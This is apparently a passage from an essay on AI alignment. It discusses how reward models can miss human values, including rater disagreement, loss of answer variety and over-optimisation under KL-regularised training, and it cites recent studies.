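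The method detects hidden context through disagreement between raters, so it would miss anything they all overlooked. For example, if none of them considered how repetitive two plans were, their judgements of the plans might agree perfectly.

Jiang and colleagues later collected much denser data on disagreement, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. They compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. This is partly expected, because any scorer will look less accurate when the differences to predict are small. But small errors matter here, because if people like two answers equally and a reward model scores them 0.05 apart, training with β at 0.01 favours the higher-scoring one by 148 to 1.

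Models can also lose variety in their answers to questions on which people disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the answers of Olmo 3's Think version lost 78% of their variety. The answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected a range of opinions or incoherence.

### Who checks which values are missing?

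To check a reward model for missing values, you need some idea of which values to look for. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. The reviewers worry that this reduces complex, culture-dependent ideas to choices between two options. They also worry that replacing human raters with synthetic data and language models will leave people fewer ways to challenge the values a system learns.

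The review examined papers rather than the models themselves, and a reward model could capture loyalty or fairness even if its developers had never defined them. But the developers would have difficulty showing that it had.

Image generators have a related problem. Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, find that developers usually combine qualities such as beauty, realism and diversity using fixed weights, even though what people want changes with the task. Researchers often evaluate the images with automatic measures that may share the assumptions of the training objective. If the objective and the measures leave out the same component, the results will look good even so.

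The studies of variety and hidden context each tested for a particular suspected omission. That is a good way to confirm such an omission, but it provides little evidence about how many others there are.

### Knowing a value without acting on it

A language model may be able to describe a value that doesn't affect what it does. For example, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time, although they could describe the even distribution they were supposed to follow.

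A model's writing is also a poor guide to its judgement. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* compares what models write with what they favour as judges, and reports that post-training makes their writing more predictable but hardly increases their preference for predictable writing. A model that writes repetitive stories might therefore still judge other people's stories reasonably well.

The best evidence that models have learned a wide range of human values comes from what they express in conversation. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with its Claude models and catalogued 3,307 values that Claude expressed. Some, such as transparency, came up in many contexts, while others appeared only in certain kinds of conversation. Nobody could have written such a list in advance, which supports Grace's case for learning values from data.

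But a system can express a value in conversation without that value counting in the objective it optimises. Claude might mention transparency because people who write about such topics usually do, because raters liked answers that mentioned it, or because transparency affects which actions it chooses. The conversations alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. A catalogue of expressed values also can't show which values are missing, since a value may be absent only because no user raised a subject where it mattered.

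Barnett proposes training another system on a model's judgements, which would build what the model has learned about values into a training objective. But a judge that is given only one answer at a time can't apply what it has learned about repetition to a thousand copies of the same answer.

These studies also cover a narrow range of behaviour. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt, and Jiang and colleagues drew 50 from each model. An answer with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in samples of that size. But with β at 0.01, an answer that scored 0.2 higher than all the others would become about 485 million times as likely relative to them. The optimised system would give it almost every time, and nobody would have checked whether it deserved its score. The over-optimisation experiments found such errors in answers that people could read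 and judge, but a plan that took decades to carry out would be harder to judge.

The loss of variety in chatbots isn't reliable evidence of what such a planner would do, either. If the planner scored whole futures instead of single answers, a repetitive future would be one answer, and a reward model could give it a low score, just as a person can give a low score to a list of five identical jokes. The reward model would have to learn this from written descriptions of such futures, because raters can't compare the futures themselves.
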